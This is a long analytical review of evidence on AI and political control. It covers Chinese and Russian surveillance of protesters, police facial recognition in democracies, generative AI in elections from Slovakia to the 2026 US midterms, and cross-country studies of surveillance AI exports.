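Police in Xinjiang use person-based prediction on people's religious and private lives, so its political effects are much more direct. *China's Algorithms of Repression* (Human Rights Watch, 2019) examined the phone app that officers use with the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, the data system that Sania and colleagues compared with Western ones. The app directed officers towards people for lawful behaviour, such as avoiding their neighbours, seldom using the front door, consuming an unusual amount of electricity or collecting money for mosques with enthusiasm.

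According to a government bulletin published by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists in its *China Cables* (2019), the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang during one week in June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them, nearly two thirds, to camps that they called "education and training", and placed another 706 in criminal detention. Chicago's police mostly did not know what to do with the 426 people they put on a list, whereas Xinjiang's police had camps ready and no independent court to ask for evidence.

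Under these conditions a forecast can't be shown to be wrong. Someone detained for avoiding the neighbours never gets the chance to show they were harmless, and the records contain only the police's judgement that they were dangerous. In Plainfield, by contrast, journalists could compare the forecasts with reported crimes and publish the failure rate.

Beijing launched its "strike hard" campaign in Xinjiang in 2014, about two years before the platform came into use, so the software did not create the repression. The platform probably increased its scale, since officers could not have checked the electricity use and movements of millions of people by hand. Despite the mass detention, China's score on Polity, a widely used measure of democracy, was −7 both before the campaign and in 2018, when the data end.

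## Facial recognition and protest in procurement and court records

Researchers cannot separate the software's effect in Xinjiang from that of the crackdown around it. The rest of China allows a better comparison, because hundreds of local governments bought surveillance software at different times and left contract records. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) uses these records to test whether unrest leads police to buy facial recognition, and whether the purchases then reduce unrest.

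"AI-tocracy" identifies which of 2,997,105 Chinese government contracts from 2013 to 2019 went to companies on a list of 7,837 Chinese makers of facial recognition software. Public security agencies, including local police, border control and offices that run "smart city" systems, signed 28,023 of these. In one 2018 contract, a police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

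The counts of unrest come from GDELT, a project that uses software to extract events from news reports around the world. It recorded 9,267 episodes in China between 2014 and 2020. Unrest here includes more than protests. In the average prefecture (an administrative area between a county and a province), about a quarter of the episodes are demonstrations and similar protests, 30% are demands, such as calls for aid or a change of policy, and 45% are threats, such as threats to boycott.

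### Unrest followed by purchases

Beraja and colleagues related each prefecture's unrest in one quarter to its police contracts in the next, with prefecture and quarter fixed effects. After a quarter with one standard deviation more unrest (18 extra episodes), police signed about 0.20 standard deviations more contracts, or roughly 0.7 extra contracts.

Most of the rise in purchases came in the quarter right after the unrest. Purchases were only slightly higher than usual beforehand, so police seem to have reacted to the unrest more than they prepared for it.

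A confounder could still drive both protests and software purchases. A building boom, for example, might leave labourers unpaid and also raise the tax revenue to buy software. The researchers therefore used weather as an instrument for unrest. A thunderstorm can keep people off the streets, and a badly handled flood can bring them out. But weather matters only when people have a reason to protest, so the researchers combined 18 weather measures with a marker for days with unrest elsewhere in China. They then used LASSO, a statistical method that drops variables with little predictive value, to choose the combinations that best predicted local unrest. The top predictor was thunder on a day of unrest elsewhere.

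With this instrument, the estimate rose to between 0.35 and 0.38 standard deviations. Part of the increase was due to chance, because the method splits the data at random. Across 100 random splits, the median estimate was 0.24, close to the 0.20 from the simple comparison. Both estimates indicate that police bought more software after unrest. They also bought more high-resolution cameras, and a year after buying the software they hired fewer people and assigned a larger share of recruits to desk jobs.

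Unrest can lead a prefecture to buy facial recognition, and this reverse causation can hide even a large effect of the software. Suppose a restless prefecture has 30 episodes of unrest a year and buys the software, while a calm one has five and does not buy it. If the software prevented a third of the restless prefecture's episodes, that prefecture would still have 20 to the calm one's five, and the software would appear to cause unrest.

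### Unrest where police already had the software

For this reason the researchers wrote that they "cannot directly estimate the effect" of the purchases on later unrest, a remark that MIT News' *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges* picks out. They used the weather a second time instead. They calculated how much unrest each quarter's weather would normally bring, and checked whether less of it occurred where police already had more AI. In simplified form, the model is

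Unrest = *a* × AI + *b* × Weather + *c* × AI × Weather

AI is the stock of police contracts up to the previous quarter, and Weather is the amount of unrest predicted from the weather. Both are measured in standard deviations, and the full model also includes two kinds of fixed effects.

The estimate of *b* is 0.92 and the estimate of *c* is −0.23. In a prefecture with an average stock of police AI, weather that is one standard deviation more conducive to unrest increases unrest by 0.92 standard deviations, or about 17 episodes. If the police have one standard deviation more AI than average, the same weather increases it by 0.69 standard deviations, or about 13 episodes, a quarter less.

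The reduction could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about half, and the basic estimate just misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Adjusting for differences in population raises the estimated reduction slightly, and the result then meets the threshold.

The estimate of *a* is −0.008, so in average weather more AI was associated with almost no reduction in unrest. Police buy the software where they expect trouble, which would make any benefit look smaller. But the evidence that it suppresses unrest comes from quarters when the weather favoured unrest, and we can infer little from it about ordinary quarters.

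Facial recognition needs pictures, so it should work better where police also have good cameras. In the study, more cameras alone did not reduce unrest, but software and cameras together cut the effect of the weather on unrest by more than half.

The researchers also ran a placebo test, repeating the analysis with AI bought by hospitals, schools and public banks, which should have no effect on unrest. If prefectures that buy a lot of AI have less unrest only because their governments are more capable, these purchases should appear to reduce unrest too. The estimate was only −0.04 and not statistically significant. Past unrest, which might have changed how a prefecture responds to the weather, made no noticeable difference.

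| Test | Estimate | Significant at the 5% level? |
|---|---|---|
| Police AI contracts in the quarter after unrest, simple comparison | +0.20 s.d. | Yes |
| The same, with weather as the instrument | +0.38 s.d. (median of +0.24 over 100 random splits) | Yes |
| Change in the effect of weather with more police AI | −0.23, from 0.92 | Only with some controls |
| Change with more police AI and cameras together | −0.57, from 0.91 | Yes |
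| Change with more AI in other agencies | −0.04, from 0.94 | No |
| Change with more unrest in the previous quarter | −0.01, from 0.98 | No |

The placebo result suggests that the industry's products reduced unrest only when police bought them, which would support the theory that a technology's political effect depends on its user's aims. The result is not conclusive, however. The estimates for police and for other agencies differ by 0.18, and if they are independent, a gap that large would appear by chance about one time in eight even if the two effects were equal.

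### Other explanations for the fall

GDELT counts only the events that news outlets report. If a city has 20 protests in a quarter and the press covers ten, censorship that cuts coverage to seven or eight would lower recorded unrest by about 25%, close to the drop in the study, with no change in the number of protests. Beraja and colleagues reply that Chinese authorities have generally not targeted news of local unrest for censorship, and that their results are similar for protests, demands and threats, which differ in political sensitivity. Prefecture fixed effects also remove constant differences in censorship, so censorship would have to tighten in the same places where police were buying AI. That is possible, since a local government alarmed by unrest might do both.

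A contract shows only that police ordered something, and the study counts a minor upgrade the same as a system for 30 million people. The researchers identified contracts by the seller, and some sellers, such as the camera maker Hikvision and the AI unit of the search company Baidu, also sell other products. Some of the "facial recognition" contracts may therefore be for data platforms or forecasting software, in which case the study measures the effect of police AI in general. Its main analysis also leaves out contracts signed by provincial governments, which make up almost 40% of those in Xinjiang.

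Even a real fall in unrest has several possible causes. People may stay at home because they fear identification, or because police have already detained the organisers. Officials who buy software after a protest may also resolve the grievance behind it, which would make residents less likely to protest in any weather. The camera result fits the first two explanations better than the third, but the data do not record people's reasons for staying at home.

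"AI-tocracy" describes a cycle in which police spending on repression pays for better software, some of it useful for further repression. After a company won its first police contract in a prefecture with above-median unrest, it produced about ten more software products over two years, an increase of 49%, and many of them were for commercial customers. Beraja and colleagues describe AI as one component of China's power to coerce, not as the main source of the regime's stability.

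### Protest under heavy surveillance

Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*, a commentary from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), argue that the evidence on digital control is ambiguous because public dissent in China kept rising as surveillance deepened. They cite the 2022 movement against lockdowns, which grew over months and ended in the "white paper" protests, where people openly criticised the central leadership.

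The figures come from the China Dissent Monitor, a project of the American organisation Freedom House that collects reports of protest from news, civil society groups and Chinese social media. Tibetan Review reports that the monitor logged more than 5,000 cases in 2025, and that the count for the first 11 months was 48% higher than a year earlier. The project's research lead, Kevin Slaten, also co-wrote the PRIO commentary, so the commentary's argument and the data are not independent.

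Freedom House's *China Dissent Monitor* (2026) recorded 846 events from April to June 2026, 45% fewer than a year before. *中國「異見」遍地開花* (吳, 2026), an article on the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, reports that the Monitor recorded 948 from July to September, a fall of 33%.

Freedom House attributes much of the decline to censorship. In February the Cyberspace Administration of China ordered platforms to remove content that "incites negative feelings", and Freedom House estimates that posts about protest on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, then fell by half. If half the posts disappeared and the protest count fell by 45%, the actual number of protests may hardly have changed. Censors were already active before the order. Freedom House found that two thirds of a sample of 2,970 Douyin posts about protest from the second half of 2025 had gone. Part of the rise in 2025 could likewise reflect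 better detection rather than more protests.

Even a real rise in protest would not contradict *AI-tocracy*, which estimates how much unrest there would have been with less software. Suppose unpaid wages would have raised a city's protests from 20 to 40, but facial recognition held them to 30. Protests would have risen by half, even though the software prevented ten. Carrozza and colleagues accept that surveillance may be suppressing some dissent, but dispute that it gives consolidated autocracies total control.

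The effect of facial recognition probably also depends on the kind of protest. Homeowners led 36% of the events that Freedom House recorded from April to June, workers 24% and rural residents 18%. Most of these people want something specific from a company or a local office and need it to know who they are. In October, nine construction workers in Shantou, in southern China, climbed onto the roof of an apartment block to demand unpaid wages. Identifying them by camera would have been of little use to the police. Someone holding up a blank sheet of paper to protest against the Communist Party has much more reason to stay anonymous. Facial recognition could therefore deter political protest while having almost no effect on wage protests, and neither GDELT's categories nor the Dissent Monitor's totals would show the difference.

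Surveillance can also provoke the unrest it is meant to prevent. Flagging too few people lets real opponents organise, but flagging too many angers harmless ones. The University of Georgia's *The "Calibration Dilemma"* gives the example of China's zero-COVID policy, under which monitoring systems marked huge numbers of people as potential risks and caused widespread unrest. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, in the Journal of Democracy, adds that frightened people hide their views, so such systems learn from evasive and censored data. This objection applies more strongly to software that predicts disloyalty than to software that matches faces, since a face is hard to disguise every day.

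Carrozza and colleagues expect AI to matter most in countries that are still becoming autocratic. China had neighbourhood committees and local informants long before it had smart cameras, so the cameras added to a working system. A government without such a network can now buy some of the same surveillance capacity from abroad.

### Demonstrators in Moscow's court records

Chinese contracts record what police bought, while Russian court files show how police used footage of a demonstration to find particular people. Moscow announced in 2017 that it had 160,000 cameras, more than 3,000 of them connected to facial recognition. *Facial recognition is helping Putin curb dissent* (Masri) describes a Reuters review of more than 2,000 court cases, which found that the cameras had played an important role in the arrests of hundreds of protesters. Police detained most of them in 2021, after anti-government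 demonstrations.

According to Reuters' *Court cases that used Russian surveillance as evidence*, most of the cases that relied on surveillance cite ordinary camera footage from the city's technology department. Only a few mention a facial recognition algorithm, and some describe comparing passport photographs with camera images. About 90% of the appeals against 153 guilty outcomes failed.

The small number of explicit mentions probably understates the use of the software. *How Russian state uses cameras against protesters*, by the Russian human rights group OVD-Info, argues that the authorities hide its use in case files. The European Court of Human Rights faced this problem in *Glukhin v. Russia*, which concerned a man arrested on the Moscow metro after a peaceful protest. Neither the case file nor the Russian prosecutors stated that police had used facial recognition. According to OVD-Info,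 the court still treated its use as proven, based on Glukhin's own account and the form of the police measures. ARTICLE 19's *European Court of Human Rights* reports that the judges found violations of his rights to privacy and free expression. The ruling came in 2023, after Russia had left the court's jurisdiction.

OVD-Info also counted 454 arrests that police made after protests had ended. Such arrests are hard to make without some way of identifying people from recordings. OVD-Info connects 363 of them with a rally for the opposition leader Alexei Navalny on 21 April 2021. Police also searched social media for people who had posted about the events, so facial recognition does not account for all of the arrests.

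After the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, police also began to use the cameras before protests. In May that year Andrey Chernyshov, a bank employee, stood alone by a fountain in central Moscow with a home-made anti-war poster. A little over a week later, police stopped him in a metro station and told him that the facial recognition system had flagged him for his activism. They released him without charge, but detained him again the same day and in the metro in three later months. He eventually left Russia.

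OVD-Info recorded at least 141 preventive detentions in 2022, many of them on national holidays, when the authorities expected protests. Reuters interviewed 29 people whom police had stopped in the metro, and 28 understood from the officers that facial recognition had flagged them. At least 12 signed a promise not to protest or an acknowledgement that police had warned them. None faced charges, so none would appear in court records.

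These accounts show how the software can keep known critics away from a protest, but not how many other people stayed at home because of it. Russia was also punishing "discrediting" the armed forces with fines and prison sentences at the time, which could have deterred people even in a city without cameras. Russia has continued to expand its surveillance. *Surveillance of the population*, by the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA), cites press reports from 2025 that St Petersburg was introducing cameras that can allegedly recognise the ethnicity of passers-by.

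### Police use in democracies

Police in democracies mostly present facial recognition as a way to catch wanted suspects. London's Metropolitan Police reported that its cameras scanned more than three million faces in the year to September 2025, leading to 962 arrests and producing ten false alerts, or about one for every 300,000 faces. The number of arrests does not show whether crime fell, because without the cameras officers might still have found some of these people and might have spent the time on other work.

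*Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities* (Johnson et al., 2024) compares 268 American cities between 1997 and 2020, as police forces adopted the software at different times. Adoption was associated with lower rates of homicide and other serious violence, and Johnson and colleagues found no widening of racial gaps in arrests for violent offences. But forces that adopt one new technology often adopt others, such as licence-plate readers, which may account for some of the difference. American police in that period also used the software mainly to identify suspects from stored pictures, so the results may not apply to police vans that scan faces on a shopping street.

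There is less evidence on protest, and nobody appears to have repeated the Chinese weather test in a democracy. In a 2019 survey for the London Policing Ethics Panel, 38% of people aged 16 to 24 said they would stay away from events if they knew police were using live facial recognition there. The survey may overstate the effect, because saying you would stay away is easier than missing an event you care about.

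Hungary offers evidence of how people actually behave when police can use facial recognition at a protest, although V-Dem classes the country as an electoral autocracy. In March 2025 its parliament made it possible to ban the Budapest Pride march and let police use facial recognition to identify attendees, who could be fined up to 200,000 forints (about €500). In June as many as 200,000 people marched, by the organisers' estimate, far more than in any previous year. The police later said they would not penalise participants.

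The threat may have kept some people away, but it clearly drew many others, and the city's mayor backed the march. The size of the march probably also protected the people in it. Moscow's police could stop Chernyshov at a ticket gate because he had protested alone. Even if software identified 200,000 marchers quickly, fining them would mean 200,000 cases, each open to challenge.

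## Election cases involving generated content

Police can avoid disclosing how they use facial recognition, but campaigns publish their material, so researchers can collect it and estimate how much of it was made with generative models. The estimates vary widely, mainly because each team counts something different.

### What the counts include

*The Role of Generative AI Use in 2024 Elections Worldwide* (2025), by the International Panel on the Information Environment, lists 215 incidents of generative AI use across the 50 countries that held competitive national elections in 2024. The data come from news media around the world, and a scientific panel vetted the results. Four in five of the countries had at least one incident. Candidates and parties produced a quarter of the incidents and foreign actors a fifth, while almost half had no known source. The paper describes 69% as having a harmful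 role in the election, but this is a judgement about each incident, and nobody measured whether any of them changed votes.

The magazine WIRED kept a list of AI uses in the 2024 elections. Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* reviews every entry and finds that half involved no deception. It also estimates the cost of making similar content without AI and concludes that the deceptive items were cheap to replicate. In January 2024, for example, New Hampshire voters received a robocall in a cloned version of President Joe Biden's voice, urging them to save their votes for November. A good impressionist could have recorded the same message. Tuquero (2024), in *'Not the AI election'*, also points to major false stories from that campaign in which AI played little part.

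The cost argument is weaker for content produced in bulk. If a fake costs $200 by hand and $1 with AI, a campaign that wants one fake saves only $199, but a campaign that wants 10,000 saves about $2 million. Few campaigns seem to have tried to deceive voters on that scale, however. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) finds that in 2024 people used generative AI to fake events less often than researchers had expected, and argues that the focus on deception hides a much wider range of uses.

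Lists of incidents leave out ordinary campaign material, so they cannot show what share of it is generated. In *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election*, Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues (2025) estimated that 5.9% of election-related images shared on social media were deepfakes, meaning AI-made images. Most were benign or not political, and the harmful ones drew 0.1% of all views on X. Realistic fabricated images were less common but attracted more engagement.

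In *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026) collected text and images from the websites, emails and X accounts of 12,977 candidates for US office between 2023 and 2025 and ran them through AI detectors. The detectors flagged 7.6% of the text samples and 6.1% of the images.

The estimate that 6.1% of campaign images were AI-made may be far too high. The researchers tested their detector on 340 images labelled by an earlier study, half of them AI-made, and it wrongly flagged about 18 of the 170 genuine ones. At that rate, it would flag more than 6.1% of campaign images even if none were AI-made. Ordinary campaign photographs are presumably easier to classify, and some of the labels may have been wrong, but the test provides little evidence that most of the flagged images were generated. The detector also missed about a third of the AI-made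 images. The significant increase in detected AI content from 2024 to 2025 in races for state legislatures and the US House is more trustworthy, because a constant error rate would not produce it.

Campaigns rarely told voters that they used AI. Only one website carried a general notice about AI, and researchers found no label on any of 505 X posts with flagged images. State laws on deceptive AI content were not associated with less AI use overall, although federal candidates covered by such laws used slightly less. Incumbents scored about 20% lower than challengers for AI use, which fits the idea that cheap tools help outsiders, but better-funded campaigns used slightly more AI than poorer ones, which does not fit that idea.

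### Advertising in the 2026 midterms

Generated content reached paid advertising on a large scale only in 2026. The Wesleyan Media Project, a research group at Wesleyan University in Connecticut, counts an advertisement as containing AI material if it carries an AI disclaimer, if news media or the tracking firm AdImpact report such material in it, or if the group's own staff spot and confirm it (*Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026).

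The project had found 33 AI-generated advertisements by May, costing about $20 million, and 164 by early September, costing just under $80 million. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that it had found 220 by 11 October, costing $137 million. For the 2024 election cycle, it had found less than $50,000 in spending on such advertisements. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) gives the total after the election.

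Part of the rise may reflect closer attention, since the method relies on journalists noticing AI. But the project considers its totals too low, because many uses leave no trace and no federal rule requires a label. The sums are still small compared with the whole market. $20 million would have been about 1% of the May total in Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*, if the two figures cover the same races.

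As spending grew, the share of advertisements with a disclaimer fell from 48% in May to 27% in October (Greenwood, 2026, *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*).

The count covers any use of AI, from a generated handshake used in place of stock footage to an invented speech. In the Texas Senate race, an advertisement for the Republican Ken Paxton showed a generated version of his Democratic opponent, James Talarico, writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering a monologue he never gave. PolitiFact describes another advertisement, by the group Citizens for Sanity, in which a lifelike Talarico calls Jesus "a radical feminist". Many viewers would recognise this as mockery, but Travis Ridout, who co-directs the Wesleyan project, warns that such advertisements may influence even people who know they are fake.

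That influence would be hard to measure from election results. Republican campaigns and groups accounted for 88% of the spending the project had found by October, so comparing races with and without AI advertisements would largely mean comparing races where Republicans spent heavily with races where they did not.

| Count | What qualifies | Number found | Share deceptive or harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
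| IPIE, 50 countries, 2024 | A use of generative AI in an election, found through news media | 215 incidents | 69% harmful |
| Knight First Amendment Institute, worldwide, 2024 | A use of AI on WIRED's list | 78 uses | About half deceptive |
| Livernoche and colleagues, Canada, 2025 | An election-related image classed as a deepfake | 5.9% of images | Most benign; harmful ones got 0.1% of views on X |
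| Gueorguieva and colleagues, United States, 2023–2025 | Candidates' own text or image that a detector flagged | 7.6% of text samples, 6.1% of images | Not assessed |
| Wesleyan Media Project, United States, to 11 October 2026 | An advertisement with any known AI use | 220 advertisements | Not assessed |

### Slovakia, 2023

On 28 September 2023, two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election, an audio recording spread on social media. In it, Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, and the journalist Monika Tódová appeared to discuss buying votes. Both said the conversation never took place, and fact-checkers at the news agency AFP found signs of AI manipulation. The recording was hard to rebut because Slovakia bans campaigning and election coverage for 48 hours before a vote. At the time, Facebook's rule against manipulated media covered video but not audio.

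Smer, the party of the former prime minister Robert Fico, came first with 22.9% of the vote, and Progressive Slovakia came second with 18.0%. *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (Altman, 2026) describes the election as a "razor-thin contest" that the recording potentially swayed. Polls had put the two parties close together, but the final gap was about 148,000 votes. To change which party came first, the recording would have had to move about 74,000 voters directly from Progressive Slovakia to Smer. That is roughly one in eight of the people who would otherwise have voted for Progressive Slovakia, a very large effect for one audio clip in two days.

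A smaller effect could still have influenced who governed. Fico's coalition won 79 of the 150 seats, and its majority depended on SNS, a nationalist party that cleared the 5% threshold by only about 18,000 votes. There is no good estimate of how many voters heard and believed the recording, or how many changed their vote because of it. Some may have turned out for Šimečka because the fake angered them.

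### Romania, 2024

Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent whom most polls had put in single digits, won the first round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024 with 22.9% of the vote. He had campaigned mainly on TikTok and reported no campaign spending. On 4 December President Klaus Iohannis declassified summaries from the intelligence services. Two days later, after Romanians abroad had begun voting in the second round, the Constitutional Court annulled the whole election.

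George and Klaus write that a Russian operation "using AI and other digital tools" reportedly influenced the first round. That phrase covers coordinated accounts, paid promotion, feed ranking and generated content, and the evidence differs greatly among them.

The domestic intelligence service described a network of about 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active in the two weeks before the vote. Almost 800 of them were created in 2016 and had done little before those two weeks. This is fairly specific evidence of coordination, but the service published a summary instead of the underlying data. The summaries likened the methods to those of Russian campaigns elsewhere but contained no proof of who ran the network.

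The evidence of paid promotion is the most concrete. According to the summaries, one TikTok user gave about $381,000 in a month to accounts that promoted Georgescu. Separately, influencers took money to describe an ideal president without naming anyone, and commenters filled in Georgescu's name. The Romanian news site Snoop then reported that tax investigators had traced the money for this campaign to the National Liberal Party, which was in government and had its own candidate. The party said someone had diverted a neutral campaign. If Snoop's report is right, a domestic rival paid for some of the promotion that helped Georgescu.

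The campaign depended on TikTok's ranking, because the feed mostly shows people videos from accounts they do not follow. The Romanian authorities alleged that TikTok gave Georgescu's videos extra reach by failing to mark them as political, although it marked other candidates' videos. TikTok denied treating him differently. The European Commission opened formal proceedings against the company that December over its recommender system and its handling of paid political content. Outsiders cannot rerun TikTok's ranking as it stood that November, so they cannot work out how many views the videos would have received under ordinary treatment.

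The evidence on generated content is the weakest of the four. The court's ruling refers to the non-transparent use of digital technologies and artificial intelligence, but neither the ruling nor the summaries identify a generated video or recording that decided the result.

The effects of the accounts and the payments can't be neatly separated from the effect of the ranking, because both worked through it. On a chronological feed, 25,000 accounts with few followers would have reached few people, but on TikTok their likes and comments could lead the ranking models to rate a video as popular. The ranking might also have spread Georgescu's videos without the network, if enough real users had liked them.

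Many voters clearly did agree with Georgescu. In November, he and another nationalist, George Simion, together won about 37% of the vote. The authorities barred Georgescu from the rerun in May 2025, and Simion alone won 41% in the first round before losing the second to Nicușor Dan, the mayor of Bucharest. Much of the nationalist vote therefore did not depend on the TikTok network, although anger at the annulment may have raised Simion's share. But even a small effect from the network could have changed the November result, because Elena Lasconi, a centre-right candidate, beat the prime minister, Marcel Ciolacu, to second place by fewer than 3,000 votes out of more than nine million.

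The annulment affected Romania's institutions regardless of how many votes the campaign had changed. It voided millions of valid ballots, and voters could see only part of the evidence for it. In January 2025 the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, warned that courts should not annul elections based on classified intelligence alone. The Economist Intelligence Unit downgraded Romania from "flawed democracy" to "hybrid regime" in its democracy index for 2024. Classifying the case under "AI" would link that downgrade to generative models, although the best evidence concerns undeclared money and coordinated accounts.

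### Denying real recordings

Generative models can also help politicians who never use them. Once the public knows that convincing fakes exist, a politician caught on a genuine recording can call it a fake. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) calls this the "liar's dividend".

In April 2023 Palanivel Thiagarajan, finance minister of the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, said that two recordings in which he seemed to accuse colleagues of corruption were machine-generated. Experts who analysed them for the news site Rest of World judged one authentic. In August 2024 Donald Trump claimed that a photograph of a large crowd at a Kamala Harris rally in Detroit was AI-made, although thousands of people attended the rally and several news organisations filmed it.

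Neither denial clearly worked. Thiagarajan lost the finance ministry within weeks, and journalists quickly disproved Trump's claim. Denials should work better when there is one recording and no other witness. Their success also depends on how much people have heard about fakes, not on how many fakes circulate. Denials could therefore work in a country with almost no generated content, and the counts in the table would not measure this.

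### Ballot initiatives and public comments

In some countries, citizens can put a law to a national or regional vote by collecting enough signatures. David Altman, a political scientist at the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile, sees these initiatives as a "safety valve" for grievances that parliaments ignore. He argues that generative AI makes them cheaper and more frequent by drafting the legal text, organising signature collection and tailoring the arguments, but weakens the public debate and civic groups that give the results their legitimacy.

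A signature requirement tests how much work a campaign can organise as well as how many people support it. Suppose an initiative needs 100,000 signatures, volunteers spend two minutes on each person they approach, and one person in ten signs. The campaign needs about 33,000 hours. If software picks out likely supporters and half of them sign, it needs fewer than 7,000. A much smaller organisation could then force a national vote without any increase in public support. The British petition experiments suggest that chatbots could help with collecting signatures in particular, since most of the extra signatures came from people who already supported the cause.

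The same saving would help a popular cause with little money, and a legislature could respond by requiring more signatures. Altman's main illustration is also imaginary. In it, a European country votes for mass deportations in 2029 after an AI-run campaign. The scenario shows how the steps could fit together, but it is not evidence that AI has put any measure on a ballot.

According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), Southern California's main air pollution authority received at least 20,000 AI-generated comments in a public consultation, and these appear to have contributed to its decision to drop a plan to phase out gas-powered appliances. The authority might have dropped the plan anyway. If the comments did contribute, generated text changed a policy without persuading voters, in one of the procedures where theory predicts that generative models will have their earliest effects. A California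 bill, SB 1159, would try to define which comments count as genuine participation, though officials would still have to work out who wrote them.

### From single cases to general effects

One well-documented case is enough to show that something can happen. Romania's annulment, for example, shows that a court can cancel an election over an online campaign. But cases get public attention because something dramatic happened, so they are a poor guide to what is typical. Suppose campaigns release 1,000 fakes, ten of them change a result, and journalists report 100, including all ten. News readers would conclude that one fake in ten changes a result, when the true figure is one in a hundred.

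The bias can also run in the opposite direction, because the most successful fake may be one that nobody detects. Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* criticises both the predictions of disaster before 2024 and the later verdict that AI had not mattered, arguing that there are too few data to support either. Researchers would need to know how many people saw each fake and how similar people who had not seen it voted.

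People who compile lists of election cases can also attribute effects to the wrong technology. Altman names Britain's 2016 Brexit referendum and Chile's 2022 constitutional plebiscite as votes with dynamics similar to those in Slovakia. The Brexit vote was more than six years before ChatGPT's release, and the Chilean vote was almost three months before it. Any effect of online campaigning in 2016 came through ranked feeds, targeted advertising and messages that people wrote.

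## Comparisons across countries

Lists of election cases leave out countries where nothing dramatic happened. Datasets that cover dozens of countries include them, so they give a better idea of what usually follows when a technology spreads. But researchers differ in what they count as the technology. Some count "AI development" in general, and others count contracts for one kind of software.

### One score for all of AI

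Chehoudi (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and democracy*, studied 72 countries that had published national AI strategies, using data from 2010 to 2023, and found that more AI development was associated with less democracy. The study uses two-way (country and year) fixed effects, so China having long been both autocratic and strong in AI can't produce the result by itself. The result depends on whether democracy did worse in countries where AI development grew faster.

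This leaves open which change caused the other. A government tightening its control might put more money into AI in the same years. Filgueiras, a political scientist, looked for combinations of conditions that go with successful AI development and found that authoritarian countries did better at it.

A single measure of AI development also hides which technology matters. In the table, four imaginary countries start with the same democracy score and get one "AI" point for each technology they adopt.

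| Country | Adopts | AI score | Change in democracy if cameras do harm and feeds do nothing | Change if cameras do harm and feeds help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | Ranked feeds | 1 | 0 | +0.10 |
| C | Facial recognition cameras | 1 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| D | Both | 2 | −0.10 | 0 |

If feeds have no effect on democracy, the best-fitting line falls by 0.05 for each additional point on the AI score. Someone who saw only that score might advise country B to restrict its feeds, which would achieve nothing. If feeds help democracy, the line is flat, and the same person would wrongly conclude that AI has no effect on democracy, when both technologies affect it.

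Chehoudi also suggests that countries with well-established parliamentary systems may cope better with AI than presidential ones. Countries rarely switch between the two, so country fixed effects absorb the system's direct effect, and Chehoudi can only test whether the relationship between AI and democracy differs between the two groups. Many old parliamentary systems are also rich European democracies, so their wealth or age might protect them instead.

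Chu, Chang and Lin (2025), in *Why does AI hinder democratization?*, group AI with information and communication technology in an even broader category. They conclude that the advance of these technologies has hindered democracy in many countries over the past ten years. They argue that AI is more useful to those who have data to use with it, and that rulers have administrative records that civil society groups lack. They prove in a mathematical model that, if so, the technology helps rulers in autocracies and fragile democracies control civil society.

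The argument fits facial recognition well, since a government has a photograph of everyone with an identity card and a protest group does not. It fits chatbots less well, because anyone can use one without a government database. A measure that includes communication technology also covers the phones that protesters use to organise. The association that Chu and colleagues found could therefore come from surveillance, as they argue, or from another technology included in the measure.

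### Trade in surveillance software

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (latest version 2025) tracks a single technology, surveillance AI, mainly facial recognition, through international sales between 2008 and 2021. Beraja, Kao and colleagues, who also studied Chinese police contracts in "AI-tocracy", started with 1,300 sources that the Carnegie Endowment had gathered for a report on AI surveillance. Software picked out the buyer, seller and year, and research assistants found that only 313 of the sources described a real deal. The team then searched the websites and press coverage of the companies in the report, and of others from a commercial list of 2,878 surveillance companies.

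The dataset contains 1,636 deals from 36 exporting countries to 136 importing ones. China made 250 of them and the United States 215. It relies on public announcements and gives the value of only about 5% of the deals, so it is a better record of which countries bought the technology than of how much they bought. The category is also still fairly broad, including both a "Safe City" system that Huawei supplied to Laos and security equipment that the German company Bosch installed on the bridge between Hong Kong, Zhuhai and Macao.

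The main analysis included only the 100 largest economies. It grouped countries with Polity scores below 7 as autocracies or weak democracies and the rest as mature democracies.

China might sell more of everything to autocracies, so the researchers compared AI with other advanced products, such as robotics and genomics. Suppose China sold AI to 70% of autocracies and weak democracies and to 50% of mature democracies, but sold robots to 95% of both. AI exports would then lean towards the less democratic group by 20 percentage points. The actual lean was 22 points, with a standard error of 10, so the true value probably lies between 2 and 42 points. American AI exports showed no such lean, and neither did any other advanced product that China sold. Adjusting for Chinese foreign aid barely changed the result.

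Chinese AI exports may lean towards less democratic countries partly because Chinese companies sell mainly to poorer countries, many of which happen to be less democratic. Beraja and colleagues repeated their calculation with 167 other characteristics of the importing countries, one at a time, and found that the exports lean towards countries with below-median income per person by about 24 points, slightly more than towards less democratic ones. Their main analysis accounts for the size of each economy but not for income per person. Ünver and Ertan (2024), in *Democratization, state capacity and developmental correlates of international artificial intelligence trade*, also found that Chinese exports cluster in countries with lower GDP per person.

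### Buying in years of unrest

Beraja and colleagues then followed the autocracies and weak democracies over time, with country and year fixed effects. When unrest was one standard deviation higher than usual, a country was about 7 percentage points more likely to buy surveillance AI from China that year. The standard error is 4 points, so the evidence is only suggestive. Allowing for each country's own trend raises the estimate to about 9 points and slightly strengthens the evidence. Purchases were not unusually high two years before the unrest or in the two years after it.

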